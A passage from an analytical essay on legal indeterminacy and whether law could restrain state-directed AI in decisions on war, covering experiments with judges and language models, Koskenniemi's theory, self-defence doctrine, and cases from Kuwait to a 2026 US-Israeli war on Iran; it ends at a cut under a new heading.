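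The sample is small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of precedent. The appendix also lists three votes as apparent mistakes, because the judges voted to reverse but gave written reasons that support conviction. Correcting these votes narrows the gap between the defendants to 40 points, but the judges are still slightly more willing to convict when the precedent favoured the defence.

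The judges' written reasons resemble the exercises in *The Bramble Bush*. According to the appendix's coding, nine judges discussed the pro-defence precedent and seven of them declined to follow it. Three called its remark on specific direction dicta, meaning a comment the earlier court did not need to reach its decision. Eleven judges discussed the pro-prosecution precedent and eight followed it. One of the eight conceded that it too was dicta, but thought the court should now make it law.

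The real tribunal had divided over the same question. In February 2013 its appeals chamber acquitted Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav general whose case closely resembles the fictional one, because he had not specifically directed his aid at crimes. Eleven months later, in the *Šainović* case, a different bench of the chamber rejected that requirement. A judge in the experiment could therefore defend either vote in legal terms, even if sympathy decided the choice between them.

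Other experiments with the same case gave mixed results on how much precedent matters. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) gave each of 48 Chinese judges one of three precedents. Of the judges given the one that strongly favoured the defendant, 60% reversed the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% of those given the two weaker ones. Only 29% mentioned the precedent in their reasons, as one might expect, since China forbids its courts to cite most earlier decisions. These results suggest that a strong precedent can influence judges even when they do not acknowledge it. But *Judges in the Lab*, which covers 299 judges in seven countries including China, found that precedent had a barely detectable effect.

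Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters*, asked 61 US federal judges whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a claim over a car accident. Some judges had to apply an older rule that picks the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to apply a looser modern standard that picks the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard, and no effect of sympathy. Lutzi's posted summary (2023, *Law Matters*) adds that judges assigned the modern standard tended to follow the older rule. Where the rule gave a plain answer and judges departed from it, the law still justified an answer even though it did not explain their decisions.

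### Experiments with language models

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war-crimes appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The precedent strongly affected its decisions and the defendant's character did not, the opposite of the pattern among the federal judges. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compares 31 federal judges with 91 students at elite American law schools, and the students, like GPT-4o, responded to the law and not to sympathy.

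Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. According to their summary of the work, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to take sympathy into account. It would acknowledge the sympathetic facts, then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran repeated the car-accident experiment with newer models. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, under both the rule and the loose standard. Posner and Saran caution that a standard gives judges some discretion, so a few of the human "errors" may have been legitimate choices. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner also argued in an April 2026 lecture that models learn the "official story" of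 law from published opinions, without access to the judges' actual reasons. Likewise, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision.

These results do weaken one realist claim, because legal materials can steer a decision-maker that ignores whether the defendant is likeable. The judges' response to sympathy is therefore evidence about judges more than about law. The accident case also supports Schauer and Solum by showing that competent readers can reach the same answer to some legal questions every time. Both findings are encouraging for a restraint keyed to law.

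But they reveal little about whether the law justified only one result in the war-crimes appeal. A model that follows whichever precedent it receives is applying Llewellyn's loose view each time. The judges who dismissed the same passage as dicta were using an equally accepted method, and a model's consistency in using one method doesn't rule out the other. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) has a similar problem with criminal sentences. The models' sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, but nobody knows the correct sentence, so it is hard to tell whether the models were accurate or merely uniform.

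Different models can also give different answers to the same legal question. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, presented models with situations in which breaking a contract would be more profitable than keeping it. On identical facts, one model recommended breach 3.9% of the time and another 100% of the time. The question is partly how to treat a legal duty, and Holmes's bad man and a scrupulous trader would answer it differently. Still, a government free to choose its model could choose one that gives legal duties very little weight.

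In the war-crimes experiment, GPT-4o had no client and could follow a recent precedent from the right court. A state-loyal AI would judge the conduct of the state it served. It would also have few international rulings to follow and have to find much of the law in what states, including its own, have done and said.

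## Koskenniemi's argument: international law between state practice and ideals

Martti Koskenniemi was a diplomat and legal adviser at Finland's foreign ministry before he became a professor in Helsinki. In a 2005 epilogue, he recalled that lawyers there, and especially at the United Nations, argued in a strict professional style that never seemed to commit them to one political result. He tried to explain how legal argument could be both strict and politically open in *From Apology to Utopia* (1989, reissued 2005), and a short version appeared as *The Politics of International Law* (1990). He drew on the American critical writers, above all David Kennedy of Harvard, but he located the contradiction in the relation between international law and the states that make it.

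### Two demands on every legal argument

States disagree about justice, and modern international lawyers generally assume that nobody can prove neutrally that one of them is right. A lawyer who tells a government that its war is illegal therefore has to offer more than a personal opinion about justice. Koskenniemi argues that this creates two demands. The lawyer's argument must be concrete, meaning that it rests on checkable facts about what states do and accept. It must also be normative, meaning that the rule applies to a state whatever that state wants.

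It is reasonable to expect international law both to reflect what states do and to provide a standard for judging them, but meeting one demand tends to defeat the other. The more closely a rule follows what states do, the less anyone can use it to criticise them, and a rule that followed their conduct perfectly would permit every war they have fought. Koskenniemi calls an argument that fails in this way an apology, in the old sense of a defence. But as a rule moves away from what states do, it becomes harder to show that it is law and not just what the lawyer hopes for, a failure he calls utopia. Someone designing a restraint on state AI that depends on the law faces a similar choice between taking the law from the government and taking it from an ideal.

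Koskenniemi thinks every school of international lawyers has run into this problem. After the First World War, Hans Kelsen and Hersch Lauterpacht blamed earlier lawyers for deferring to governments, and insisted that rules have a formal legal source. American writers such as Myres McDougal found such rules remote from world politics and treated law as a means to social goals. But if law is whatever proves effective, it justifies whatever the powerful do. McDougal avoided this by naming values the law should serve, and critics could then ask whose values they were. Most lawyers now mix these approaches. Koskenniemi thinks this works only until somebody disagrees, because each side must then defend its position as either binding or realistic.

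### Arguing up from consent and down from justice

*From Apology to Utopia* distinguishes two directions of argument. An ascending argument starts from what states do or agree to and builds up to a rule. A descending argument starts from a standard above states, such as justice or the needs of the world community, and works down to what states must do.

Ascending and descending arguments tend to turn into each other when challenged. Suppose a state denies that it ever accepted some limit on the use of force. Its opponent points to a vote the state cast fifteen years ago and to its silence since. The state replies that it meant neither as acceptance. The opponent can no longer appeal to the state's own will, so it has to argue that a state's votes and long silences ought to bind it, which is a descending argument. Someone who begins with justice has the opposite problem. When the other side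 asks whose idea of justice this is, the safest answer is that states generally accept it, which is an ascending argument.

Koskenniemi illustrates this with a dispute between Denmark and Norway over Eastern Greenland, which they brought to the Permanent Court of International Justice. Norway first argued that it had occupied the territory and, as a sovereign equal, did not need other states' approval. Denmark first relied on general recognition, arguing that a title valid against everyone could not depend on what Norway chose to do. Later, Norway argued that a generally recognised rule gave title to the occupier, while Denmark argued that Norway could not have occupied land that Denmark already held in fact. In 1933 the Court ruled for Denmark on the grounds of both fact and recognition. Since each state had used both kinds of argument, Koskenniemi concludes that a preference for one kind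 could not have decided the case. The judges had to interpret both the facts and recognition in Denmark's favour, and he thinks they could hardly justify doing so against Norway's own interpretation.

That conclusion is open to doubt, because two parties can make the same kinds of argument even when one has much better evidence. The Court also relied on a 1919 conversation in which Norway's foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Greenland. Koskenniemi could answer that Norway no longer wished to keep this promise, so the judges still had to apply a standard that overrode what it then wanted. Even so, a state's own promise is a better reason for ruling against it than the judges' sense of justice.

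### Whether custom lets a state invade to stop mass killing

The UN Charter contains no express exception for stopping a massacre, but some states and scholars argue that custom supplies one. Suppose a government is killing members of a minority by the tens of thousands. A veto blocks the Security Council, and a neighbouring state prepares to send in its army. Its lawyers might argue with those of a state that opposes the invasion as follows:

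1. The intervening state argues up from practice. India's invasion in 1971 ended mass killing in what became Bangladesh, Tanzania overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979, and NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to protect the Albanians of Kosovo. When Russia asked the Council to demand an end to the bombing, 12 of the 15 members voted against. States do this and others put up with it, so custom allows it.
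2. The opposing state calls this an apology for power. States also torture prisoners, and that has not made torture lawful. The ban on force must bind governments that would like to break it, so it has to stand above their conduct.
3. The intervening state agrees that some rules stand above conduct, and argues down from one of them. No state may opt out of the ban on genocide. A legal order that protected a murderous government's borders at the expense of the people inside them would defeat its own purpose.
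4. The opposing state calls this utopian and argues up from consent. States agreed to outlaw genocide, but they never agreed that any neighbour may invade to stop it. India relied largely on self-defence in 1971. In 2000 the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that then had 133 members, rejected any right of humanitarian intervention.

Each state is now making the kind of argument the other made before, and the exchange could continue. The intervening state might reply that declarations are easy to make, and that no coalition of governments tried to put Amin back in power.

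Two states can also cite the same event on opposite sides of a dispute. In 1978 Vietnam invaded Cambodia and removed the Khmer Rouge, under whom well over a million people had died. A state defending an intervention can cite the invasion itself as practice, while a state opposing it can cite Vietnam's explanation that it was defending itself and the General Assembly's 1979 call for foreign troops to leave. To choose between these arguments, a lawyer needs to know whether deeds count for more than words. In its 2018 conclusions on how to identify custom, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, counted both physical acts and statements as practice and declined to rank them in advance.

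Still, the intervening state has the weaker case, even though it can give a professionally acceptable answer at every stage. The Commission also requires practice to be widespread, representative and consistent. A few interventions in fifty years fall well short of that, and the interveners mostly defended them on other grounds. Most international lawyers doubt that the right exists.

### Why clearer drafting would not settle it

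Koskenniemi thinks a choice remains even where the words are perfectly clear, so he doesn't see this indeterminacy as Hart's open texture on a larger scale. Critical Legal Thinking's *Martti Koskenniemi* (2017), an introduction by the political scientist Jean-François Thibault, explains this difference.

Suppose states adopt a treaty that allows force without the Security Council's approval once an independent panel certifies that a government has killed 50,000 civilians within a year. The panel certifies 61,000 deaths in one country. Nobody disputes what the words mean, but the country never joined the treaty, and its lawyers ask why the treaty should affect its rights. In another country the panel counts 46,000 deaths and the killing is getting faster, so the rule does not yet allow force even though the reason for it applies. In a third, the panel counts 70,000 deaths, but the killers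 fell from power last month, so the rule allows force after the reason for it has gone. Fuller raised the same difficulty about a rule banning vehicles from a park, using the example of a truck mounted on a pedestal as a memorial.

A lawyer can exploit such gaps between a rule and its purpose, or appeal to a competing rule or an exception. Koskenniemi therefore claims in the epilogue that one can defend any course of action with "professionally impeccable legal arguments". This claim is very close to the premise that a respectable legal case exists for almost any use of force.

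According to Critical Legal Thinking, Koskenniemi regards the openness of international law as central to why states accept it, not as a drafting mistake. Governments cannot foresee everything they will want, so they sign texts that leave them some flexibility, and few might sign a text that did not.

Precise rules do settle some questions, however. For much of the twentieth century, states disagreed about the width of the territorial sea, the belt of water that a coastal state controls, and claimed anywhere from 3 to 200 nautical miles. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea set a limit of 12 in 1982, and disputes about the number have largely ended. Even the United States, which has never joined the convention, adopted 12 miles in 1988. Koskenniemi could reply that the limit holds because most governments are content with it. He may be right, but that would still mean clear words can settle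 a matter once interests roughly agree, although governments agree much less about when they may fight.

### Predictable outcomes and structural bias

Like Singer, Koskenniemi denies in *A Response* (2006) that legal decisions are random, though he keeps his thesis in its strongest form. He describes a practice in which "no solution is more plausible than any other solution", yet particular institutions still prefer particular types of outcome, which he calls structural bias. Someone who knows an institution well can often predict which argument will succeed there, because its members share a mainstream answer to most problems. On his account, such predictions rest on knowledge of the institution, since the rules for making a competent argument, which he compares to a grammar, would also have allowed the losing argument.

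One of his examples, from a 2007 article, is a dispute between Ireland and Britain over a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, that made nuclear fuel containing plutonium. Ireland took it to tribunals under the law of the sea and under a treaty on pollution in the north-east Atlantic, and the European Commission then took Ireland to the EU's own court for doing so. Lawyers could treat the dispute as one about oceans, access to environmental information or the EU's authority over its members. In 2001 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea observed that similar provisions in different treaties might not lead to the same results, so the outcome can depend more on which tribunal hears a case than on the arguments made there.

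Koskenniemi came to put more weight on bias than on indeterminacy. He announced this change of focus in a second *The politics of international law* (2009), twenty years after the first, but said he was "as committed as ever" to the indeterminacy of legal arguments. Rajagopal, in *Martti Koskenniemi's From Apology to Utopia*, reports that Koskenniemi considered bias, particularly against the countries of the Third World, the book's main political point.

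Structural bias makes law predictable where institutions decide legal questions. Before a war, that institution is usually the government that wants to fight, and its bias is easy to guess. An AI that learned to read the law as its own defence ministry does would share the ministry's bias, however good the AI's legal technique.

### The culture of formalism

Koskenniemi became a defender of legal argument even though he believes it can support any action. In *The Gentle Civilizer of Nations* (2001), a history of the international law profession, he praised what he called a "culture of formalism", in which people argue about power in legal language that is open to everyone on equal terms.

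Koskenniemi's dislike of the alternatives explains much of this. Jochen von Bernstorff, in *Sisyphus was an international lawyer* (2006), traces that dislike partly to the bombing of Yugoslavia, which many people defended on moral grounds when the legal case looked weak. Koskenniemi objected that a moral conviction is private, so opponents cannot contest it in public. He also thought that people who fight in the name of humanity easily come to see the enemy's dead as outside the community, and he saw this in how people spoke of Serbs killed by NATO's bombs. A legal claim requires the speaker to step back from personal preference and give a reason that would hold in other cases.

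The form of a legal argument does not determine the outcome, but whoever uses the argument has to accept it from others. A government that claims a right to destroy a neighbour's new missile site has to accept that the neighbour has the same right against it. Some governments would be unwilling to accept that, but one much stronger than its neighbours might accept it readily, since none of them could act on it.

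### Critics of the thesis

Koskenniemi argued in 1989 that international law cannot serve its purpose, because that purpose is to settle problems and the law cannot determine an outcome. Von Bernstorff accepts much of Koskenniemi's analysis but rejects this harsh conclusion, which he says comes from Koskenniemi's definition of the law's purpose. He cites the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who thought that court decisions have no ultimate legal foundation but still calm disputes and let people plan. On this view, a ruling can be useful even if the opposite ruling would have been just as defensible.

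This is a good defence of courts, but it doesn't save a restraint on state AI that depends on the law. Such a restraint works only if the law can separate lawful orders from unlawful ones before anyone acts, and Koskenniemi said it could not. Von Bernstorff himself notes that international law relies mainly on each state's reading of its own obligations, which the lawyer Leo Gross called "auto-interpretation", and that this makes indeterminacy a more acute problem. He also worries that the critique helps people who think only power counts.

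Erhan Bulut (2025), reviewing the 1990 article, calls its reasoning circular and its conclusions indefinite. The charge of circularity has some force. A rule seems to meet both of Koskenniemi's demands at once if a state accepted it in advance and is still bound by it when the state would rather break it. Koskenniemi would reply that the state will dispute what it accepted, and that any answer to that dispute relies on an outside standard. That is a serious problem in a close case. But Iraq had joined the United Nations in 1945, and its lawyers could not plausibly have said in 1990 that the Charter left it free to annex another member.

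Other writers have argued about Koskenniemi's structuralist method, which treats international law as a language and looks for the rules by which speakers form acceptable statements. Scott, in *History as Deconstruction, History as Reconstruction*, applies to the book the philosopher Jacques Derrida's criticism of structuralism, which began from the question of time. This matters because a description of all the available arguments can leave out how their force changes. Koskenniemi had partly answered this criticism in 2006, when he wrote that invoking sovereignty was a completely different act in 1873, 1919, 1965 and 2006. He compared lawyers to dancers he had seen cross a stage in slow motion for almost six hours, whose steps stayed the same but came to mean something else to the audience. After a symposium on the book in the *Leiden Journal of International Law*, he defended structuralism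 as a still powerful way to analyse law in *What is Critical Research in International Law?* (2016).

English grammar allows both "I saw him at the station" and "I did not see him at the station", but a witness has to choose between them according to the facts. Koskenniemi thinks that only the listeners' preferences can settle the choice between two competent legal arguments. This is the controversial part of his view, and the pattern of argumentative moves does not prove it.

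### Having to justify a war in shared terms

Some scholars who study how governments use law draw a more hopeful lesson from the importance of the audience. Abram Chayes was the US State Department's legal adviser in October 1962, when President Kennedy's advisers considered bombing the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy instead ordered a naval "quarantine" of the island with the backing of the Organization of American States, and his lawyers deliberately avoided claiming self-defence under Article 51. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (1974), Chayes explained that stretching the article to cover a threatening deployment would have let each government decide for itself when to use force, and nobody could have criticised its decision intelligently. The Soviet Union could have used the same argument to claim self-defence against American missiles in Turkey.

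Chayes argued that the need for a public justification made some options more attractive than others and shaped how the government carried out the one it chose, though he did not think that law dictated the choice. It's hard to say how much of the restraint came from law, since the air force could not promise to destroy every missile and a blockade gave the Soviet leaders time to back down. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised Kennedy to bomb the sites, said the next year that the survival of states is not a matter of law.

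Thomas Franck, an American international lawyer, argued in *The Power of Legitimacy among Nations* (1990) that governments feel a pull to comply with rules they see as legitimate, and that clarity is one source of this pull. Evading a clear rule is easier to notice, and so more embarrassing, than evading a vague one. In *The Power of Deliberation* (2011), Ian Johnstone described the audience for states' legal arguments as an "interpretive community" of officials, lawyers and others who share conventions about good legal argument. A state cannot control whether this community finds its arguments convincing.

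These arguments are compatible with much of what Koskenniemi says. If audiences decide which of two competent arguments wins, a government that needs their support has a reason to avoid the weaker one. But this constraint depends on the government needing that support before it acts. Kennedy needed the votes of Latin American governments before the quarantine began. The government that orders the strike on the missile site doesn't need anyone's vote, and it may decide to put up with criticism afterwards.

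### Available arguments and persuasive ones

A state can make a formally proper legal argument even for annexation. When Crimea's leaders declared independence from Ukraine in March 2014, they cited the International Court of Justice's 2010 opinion that Kosovo's declaration of independence had not violated international law. President Putin, announcing that Russia would take Crimea, quoted the same opinion and what the United States had told the Court in Kosovo's favour. But the Court had not said that a state could annex territory its troops had taken control of. The UN General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's borders by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. Governments vote for political reasons too, but few international lawyers outside Russia defended the annexation.

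Koskenniemi's thesis therefore supports the objection's first premise only if a respectable argument means one with the correct form. A capable AI could produce such an argument for both the strike on the missile site and the seizure of the coastal province. But the premise needs arguments that trained lawyers would take seriously, and they would treat these two very differently. Koskenniemi would attribute the difference to the profession's preferences rather than the law itself, but an AI could learn it either way. How far lawyers' judgments permit war depends largely on self-defence, the justification that governments use most often.

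## Self-defence: how much the law on using force leaves open

Most governments that attack another country say they are defending themselves. Lawyers disagree about how serious an attack must be to trigger the right of self-defence, how early a state may act, when it may respond to an armed group, and how much force it may use. On each of these questions, some governments read the right narrowly and others read it widely.

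*Methodological Choices and Debates Concerning the Non-Use of Force* (Corten, 2020) contrasts two approaches behind these disputes. Lawyers who take the restrictive approach start from the Charter's text and ask whether states as a whole have agreed to change it. Those who take the extensive approach give more weight to custom and to what the most active states do, so they are quicker to conclude that the law permits new uses of force.

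### What counts as an armed attack

The leading decision is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and mined the country's harbours. It claimed to be defending El Salvador, whose own rebels received weapons through Nicaragua.

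The Court rejected this claim by 12 votes to 3. It held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that a "mere frontier incident" is not. A state that sends armed bands across a border commits an armed attack if their raid is serious enough that it would count as one had regular troops carried it out. Giving rebels weapons or supplies is not by itself an armed attack, although it may break other rules.

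On this narrow reading, a state can suffer illegal force and still have no right to respond with force. The United States has never accepted this, and holds that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence. Robert Jennings, the British judge, dissented partly because he thought supplying arms could be an important part of an armed attack when the state was also involved in other ways.

It is also unclear whether small attacks can be counted together. Suppose a militia kills two soldiers a month for a year. No single incident may be grave enough, but under the wide reading they can be added together. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), which arose from US attacks on Iranian platforms in the Gulf, the Court considered a series of incidents cumulatively and found that they still fell short. It has never clearly endorsed or rejected this method. It also did not rule out that a mine striking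 one warship might be enough, so even the narrow threshold may not be very high.

### How early a state may act

Read literally, the words "if an armed attack occurs" in Article 51 mean that a state must wait until an attack begins before using force in self-defence. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, has repeatedly declared that Article 51 is restrictive and that states should not reinterpret it.

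Other states accept force against an imminent attack. They usually cite the *Caroline*, a steamer that carried supplies to rebels in British-ruled Canada. In December 1837 a British force seized the ship at its mooring on the American side of the Niagara River and set it on fire. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted this test and claimed to have met it. Opponents of anticipatory force point out that states could lawfully go to war in 1837, and that the Charter took this freedom away.

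A wider reading allows a state to use force at its last opportunity to prevent an attack, even if the attack is months away. In *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (Just Security, 2026), the law professors Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton attribute this reading to Israel, the United Kingdom and Australia. The reading still requires that someone is going to attack. Preventive force goes further, because the state attacks a rival that might become dangerous later.

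Very few states argue that preventive force is lawful. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, argues in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) that the US government has never adopted preventive self-defence as a legal theory. The Bush administration came close to doing so in its 2002 National Security Strategy, which defended acting against a threat even when the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain.

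### Attacks by armed groups

A state attacked by a foreign militia may want to strike the militia's camps or the forces of the country that supports the militia. To attack the supporting country, it has to meet the test from the Nicaragua case by showing that the country sent the militia or was substantially involved in its attacks.

The narrow reading requires the same link before a state may strike the camps, because they stand on another country's territory. In a 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank, the Court described self-defence as a response to an armed attack by one state against another. The wide reading allows force against the group if the host country is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. The United States relied on this doctrine in 2014 when it began bombing Islamic State in Syria without the government's consent.

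Only a few states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Turkey and Israel, have openly endorsed the doctrine. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, lists "unwilling or unable" and "expanded imminence" among the terms that states introduced after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to reshape the law, and finds that states are still deeply divided over them. Even the doctrine's supporters take it to permit force only against the group, not against the host state's army or government.

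### Necessity and proportionality

On the narrow reading of these two requirements, a state must try peaceful means if it has time, and may then use only the force it needs to stop the attack. Britain acted consistently with this reading in 1982, when it retook the Falkland Islands from Argentina without bombing the Argentine mainland.

The wide reading also lets a state use enough force to deter or prevent future attacks, which can justify a much larger operation. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein went further, arguing that a state fighting a war of self-defence may continue until it has crushed the enemy, even if this is disproportionate to the original attack.

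### How the wide readings combine

Each wide reading relaxes one condition, and together they can make a small incident grounds for war. The government that wants to destroy its neighbour's missile site has no case on the narrow readings. The neighbour armed the militia but, as far as anyone knows, did not send it. The raid ended eight months ago, and nothing shows that the neighbour is about to fire the new missiles.

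The foreign ministry's lawyers can use the wide readings to answer each of these points. They call the supply of weapons substantial involvement, so the militia's raid becomes the neighbour's own attack. They treat the raid and earlier border incidents as one continuing attack, so they don't have to show that a new one is imminent. If proportionality depends on future danger, the government may destroy this site and perhaps every other missile base in the country.

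Some government or scholar has defended something close to each step, but the whole argument can be much weaker than any single step. Suppose a fair-minded lawyer gives each of three disputed readings an independent, even chance of being right. If the government's case needs all three, its chance of being right is one in eight. If any one of them is enough, the chance is seven in eight, which is why lawyers like to offer alternative arguments. The AI in the hypothetical case checked only that states and scholars had defended each step, so it could not tell whether the case needed every step or whether any one was enough.

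Even when combined, the wide readings require force to respond to an earlier attack or a serious threat. They are therefore most permissive between old enemies. India and Pakistan could each list many hostile acts by the other, while Denmark and Sweden would have difficulty finding one from the past two centuries.

### Utterable, plausible and accepted arguments

The objection tends to conflate offering a legal argument for a war, offering a plausible one, and getting other states to accept it. A government can offer a legal argument for any war. The argument is plausible if competent lawyers with no stake in the war take it seriously, even if most of them reject it. Other states accept it if most of them treat the war as lawful.

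The first premise requires arguments that are plausible, not just possible to make. Other governments don't have to accept them, though acceptance is useful evidence of what the law is. Acceptance is hard to measure, because a government that stays silent may agree, fear the attacker or not care.

### Iraq's annexation of Kuwait

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it told the Security Council that a new revolutionary government there had asked for help. A government may invite foreign troops, so the argument had a proper legal form. But Iraq had set up this government itself, and dissolved it within days by annexing the country. Iraq then claimed that Kuwait had historically been part of its territory, although it had recognised Kuwait's independence in 1963.

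Neither argument was plausible. The Council imposed sanctions four days after the invasion, and in November it voted 12 to 2, with China abstaining, to authorise states to use force. A coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait by the end of February 1991. The Council's rejection of Iraq's claims helped the coalition to form, but Iraq left because the coalition defeated it in war. No permanent member of the Council had been willing to use its veto to protect Iraq.

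### The invasion of Iraq in 2003

The legal case for invading Iraq in 2003 relied mainly on Security Council authorisation, not self-defence. The United States and the United Kingdom argued that the 1991 ceasefire had only suspended the Council's authorisation of force from the Kuwait war, and that Iraq had revived that authorisation by breaching its duty to disarm. Resolution 1441, adopted unanimously in November 2002, found Iraq in breach and warned of "serious consequences", but did not say clearly who would decide what those should be.

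This argument was barely plausible. Christopher Greenwood, a British international lawyer who later became a judge of the International Court of Justice, defended it. The British attorney general privately advised that there was a reasonable case for it, but that he could not be confident a court would agree. Most international lawyers outside the two governments thought the invasion needed a new resolution.

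Other states did not generally accept it. The United States, the United Kingdom and Spain gave up on a further resolution when they could not win enough support, and France had threatened a veto. Dozens of governments backed the invasion, but many more opposed it. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, called the invasion illegal the following year, long after the invaders had overthrown the Iraqi government.

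The uncertainty was more about who could decide that the old authorisation was in force again than about vague words, so even a perfectly clear definition of "armed attack" would not have helped.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia recognised two separatist regions of eastern Ukraine, Donetsk and Luhansk, as independent states on 21 February 2022. Three days later it invaded Ukraine, claiming to defend the regions at their request. President Putin also cited NATO's expansion and accused Ukraine of genocide.

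The claim imitated the form of collective self-defence, but the two "states" were parts of Ukraine that Russian-backed forces controlled, and no UN member except Russia then recognised them. Even a genuine right to defend them would not have justified marching on Kyiv. Hardly any lawyers outside Russia defended the argument, so it does not count as plausible.

Russia vetoed a resolution in the Security Council. In the General Assembly's vote of 141 to 5, 35 states abstained, but abstaining does not amount to accepting that the invasion was self-defence. On 16 March the International Court of Justice ordered Russia, by 13 votes to 2, to suspend its operations while the Court considered Ukraine's case. Russia ignored the order and was still fighting four years later, despite heavy sanctions and large foreign arms supplies to Ukraine.

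### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, while the US was still negotiating with Iran over its nuclear programme. Both governments claimed self-defence in letters to the Security Council, as Meletis (2026) reports in *The attack on Iran at the UN*. In the US *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Ambassador Michael Waltz called the campaign the latest stage of a conflict in which US forces had already struck Iran in June 2025. He argued that diplomacy had failed and that anyone assessing how imminent the threat was had to consider Iran's conduct since 1979.

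Six weeks later the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, gave a fuller defence in the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He combined several of the wide readings:

- He cited well over 100 attacks on US personnel and facilities between 2021 and 2024 by Iranian forces and the militias that Iran supports, and held Iran responsible.
- He treated these attacks, together with Iran's missile and drone attacks on Israel in 2024, as evidence of a conflict that had never ended. The ceasefire of June 2025 had only paused it.
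- Because the conflict was continuing, he argued, the United States did not have to show that a new attack was imminent or apply the tests of necessity and proportionality again.
- If those tests did apply, he thought the campaign would pass them, because they should take account of the whole series of attacks and the force needed to prevent more.

Finucane replied in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026) that Rubinstein had confused two bodies of law. One governs how armies fight and applies whenever an armed conflict exists, and the capture of a single soldier may be enough to start one. The other governs whether a state may attack at all. If an existing conflict made an attack lawful, Russia could have justified its 2022 invasion by citing its conflict with Ukraine since 2014.

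Finucane also found little authority for the claim about necessity and proportionality. Rubinstein relied on a 2016 speech by an earlier legal adviser, Brian Egan, who was discussing armed groups and whether a state must show imminence again. Egan did not say that the necessity and proportionality tests lapse. President Trump had publicly declared the June 2025 war over.

Rubinstein's theory could apply well beyond Iran. An armistice halted the Korean War in 1953, but no peace treaty followed, and North and South Korea both still prepare for war. Either state could argue that the war continues and that it may attack without showing any new necessity, although 70 years without large-scale fighting would weaken that argument.

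Few independent lawyers accepted the case for the 2026 war, even among those sympathetic to Israel's position. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), the Israeli law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen recall defending Israel's June 2025 attack as part of its response to a continuing attack by Iran and its allies. They thought the same argument was much harder to make in 2026, because ceasefires had sharply reduced the fighting and the earlier strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme. They considered the separate American claim even weaker. CPNN's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* reproduces a letter whose signatories found no evidence of an imminent Iranian threat.

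The June 2025 attack therefore had a plausible legal defence, which a minority of lawyers accepted. The defence of the 2026 war was weaker, and its plausibility was borderline. It relied on doctrines that some competent lawyers recognise, but several of the lawyers most open to those doctrines thought the facts no longer fitted them.

Governments were much less critical than lawyers. Canada and Australia supported the operation, while Spain, and later Italy, called it illegal. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said it was "not the time to lecture our partners and allies". Belgium's foreign minister admitted that the operation did not comply with international norms but called it justified for global security. These examples suggest that many governments that backed the war's aims avoided endorsing its legal basis.

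The Security Council did not settle the matter either. On 11 March it condemned Iran's attacks on neighbouring states by 13 votes to none, according to Global Issues' *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails* (2026). The resolution did not mention the US and Israeli strikes, as AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026) notes. A Russian draft urging all parties to stop fighting received only four votes, with two against and nine abstentions, according to RTHK's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attack on Gulf* (2026).

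Shany and Cohen suggest that some governments saw the war as illegal but legitimate. Dannenbaum and Hamilton reply that neither attacker proposed a rule that it would let other states use, and that governments may have held back out of fear of the United States. Their reply is a good reason not to count governments' mild reaction to the war as agreement that the law has changed. But later governments may cite the reaction as agreement, especially if states react as mildly to the next war.

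Fighting slowed after a ceasefire in April but did not end. In June, after new US strikes, Iran attacked US bases and itself invoked Article 51, as ANI's *Iran Cites UN Self-Defence for Retaliatory Strikes on US* (2026) reports. The two countries signed a memorandum that month aimed at ending the war, but they were still exchanging strikes in early December, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). In November, Trump had told CNN that renewed US attacks were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress, a condition that concerned the negotiations rather than the Charter, as Salem (2026) reports in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*.

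### Whether rejection restrained anyone

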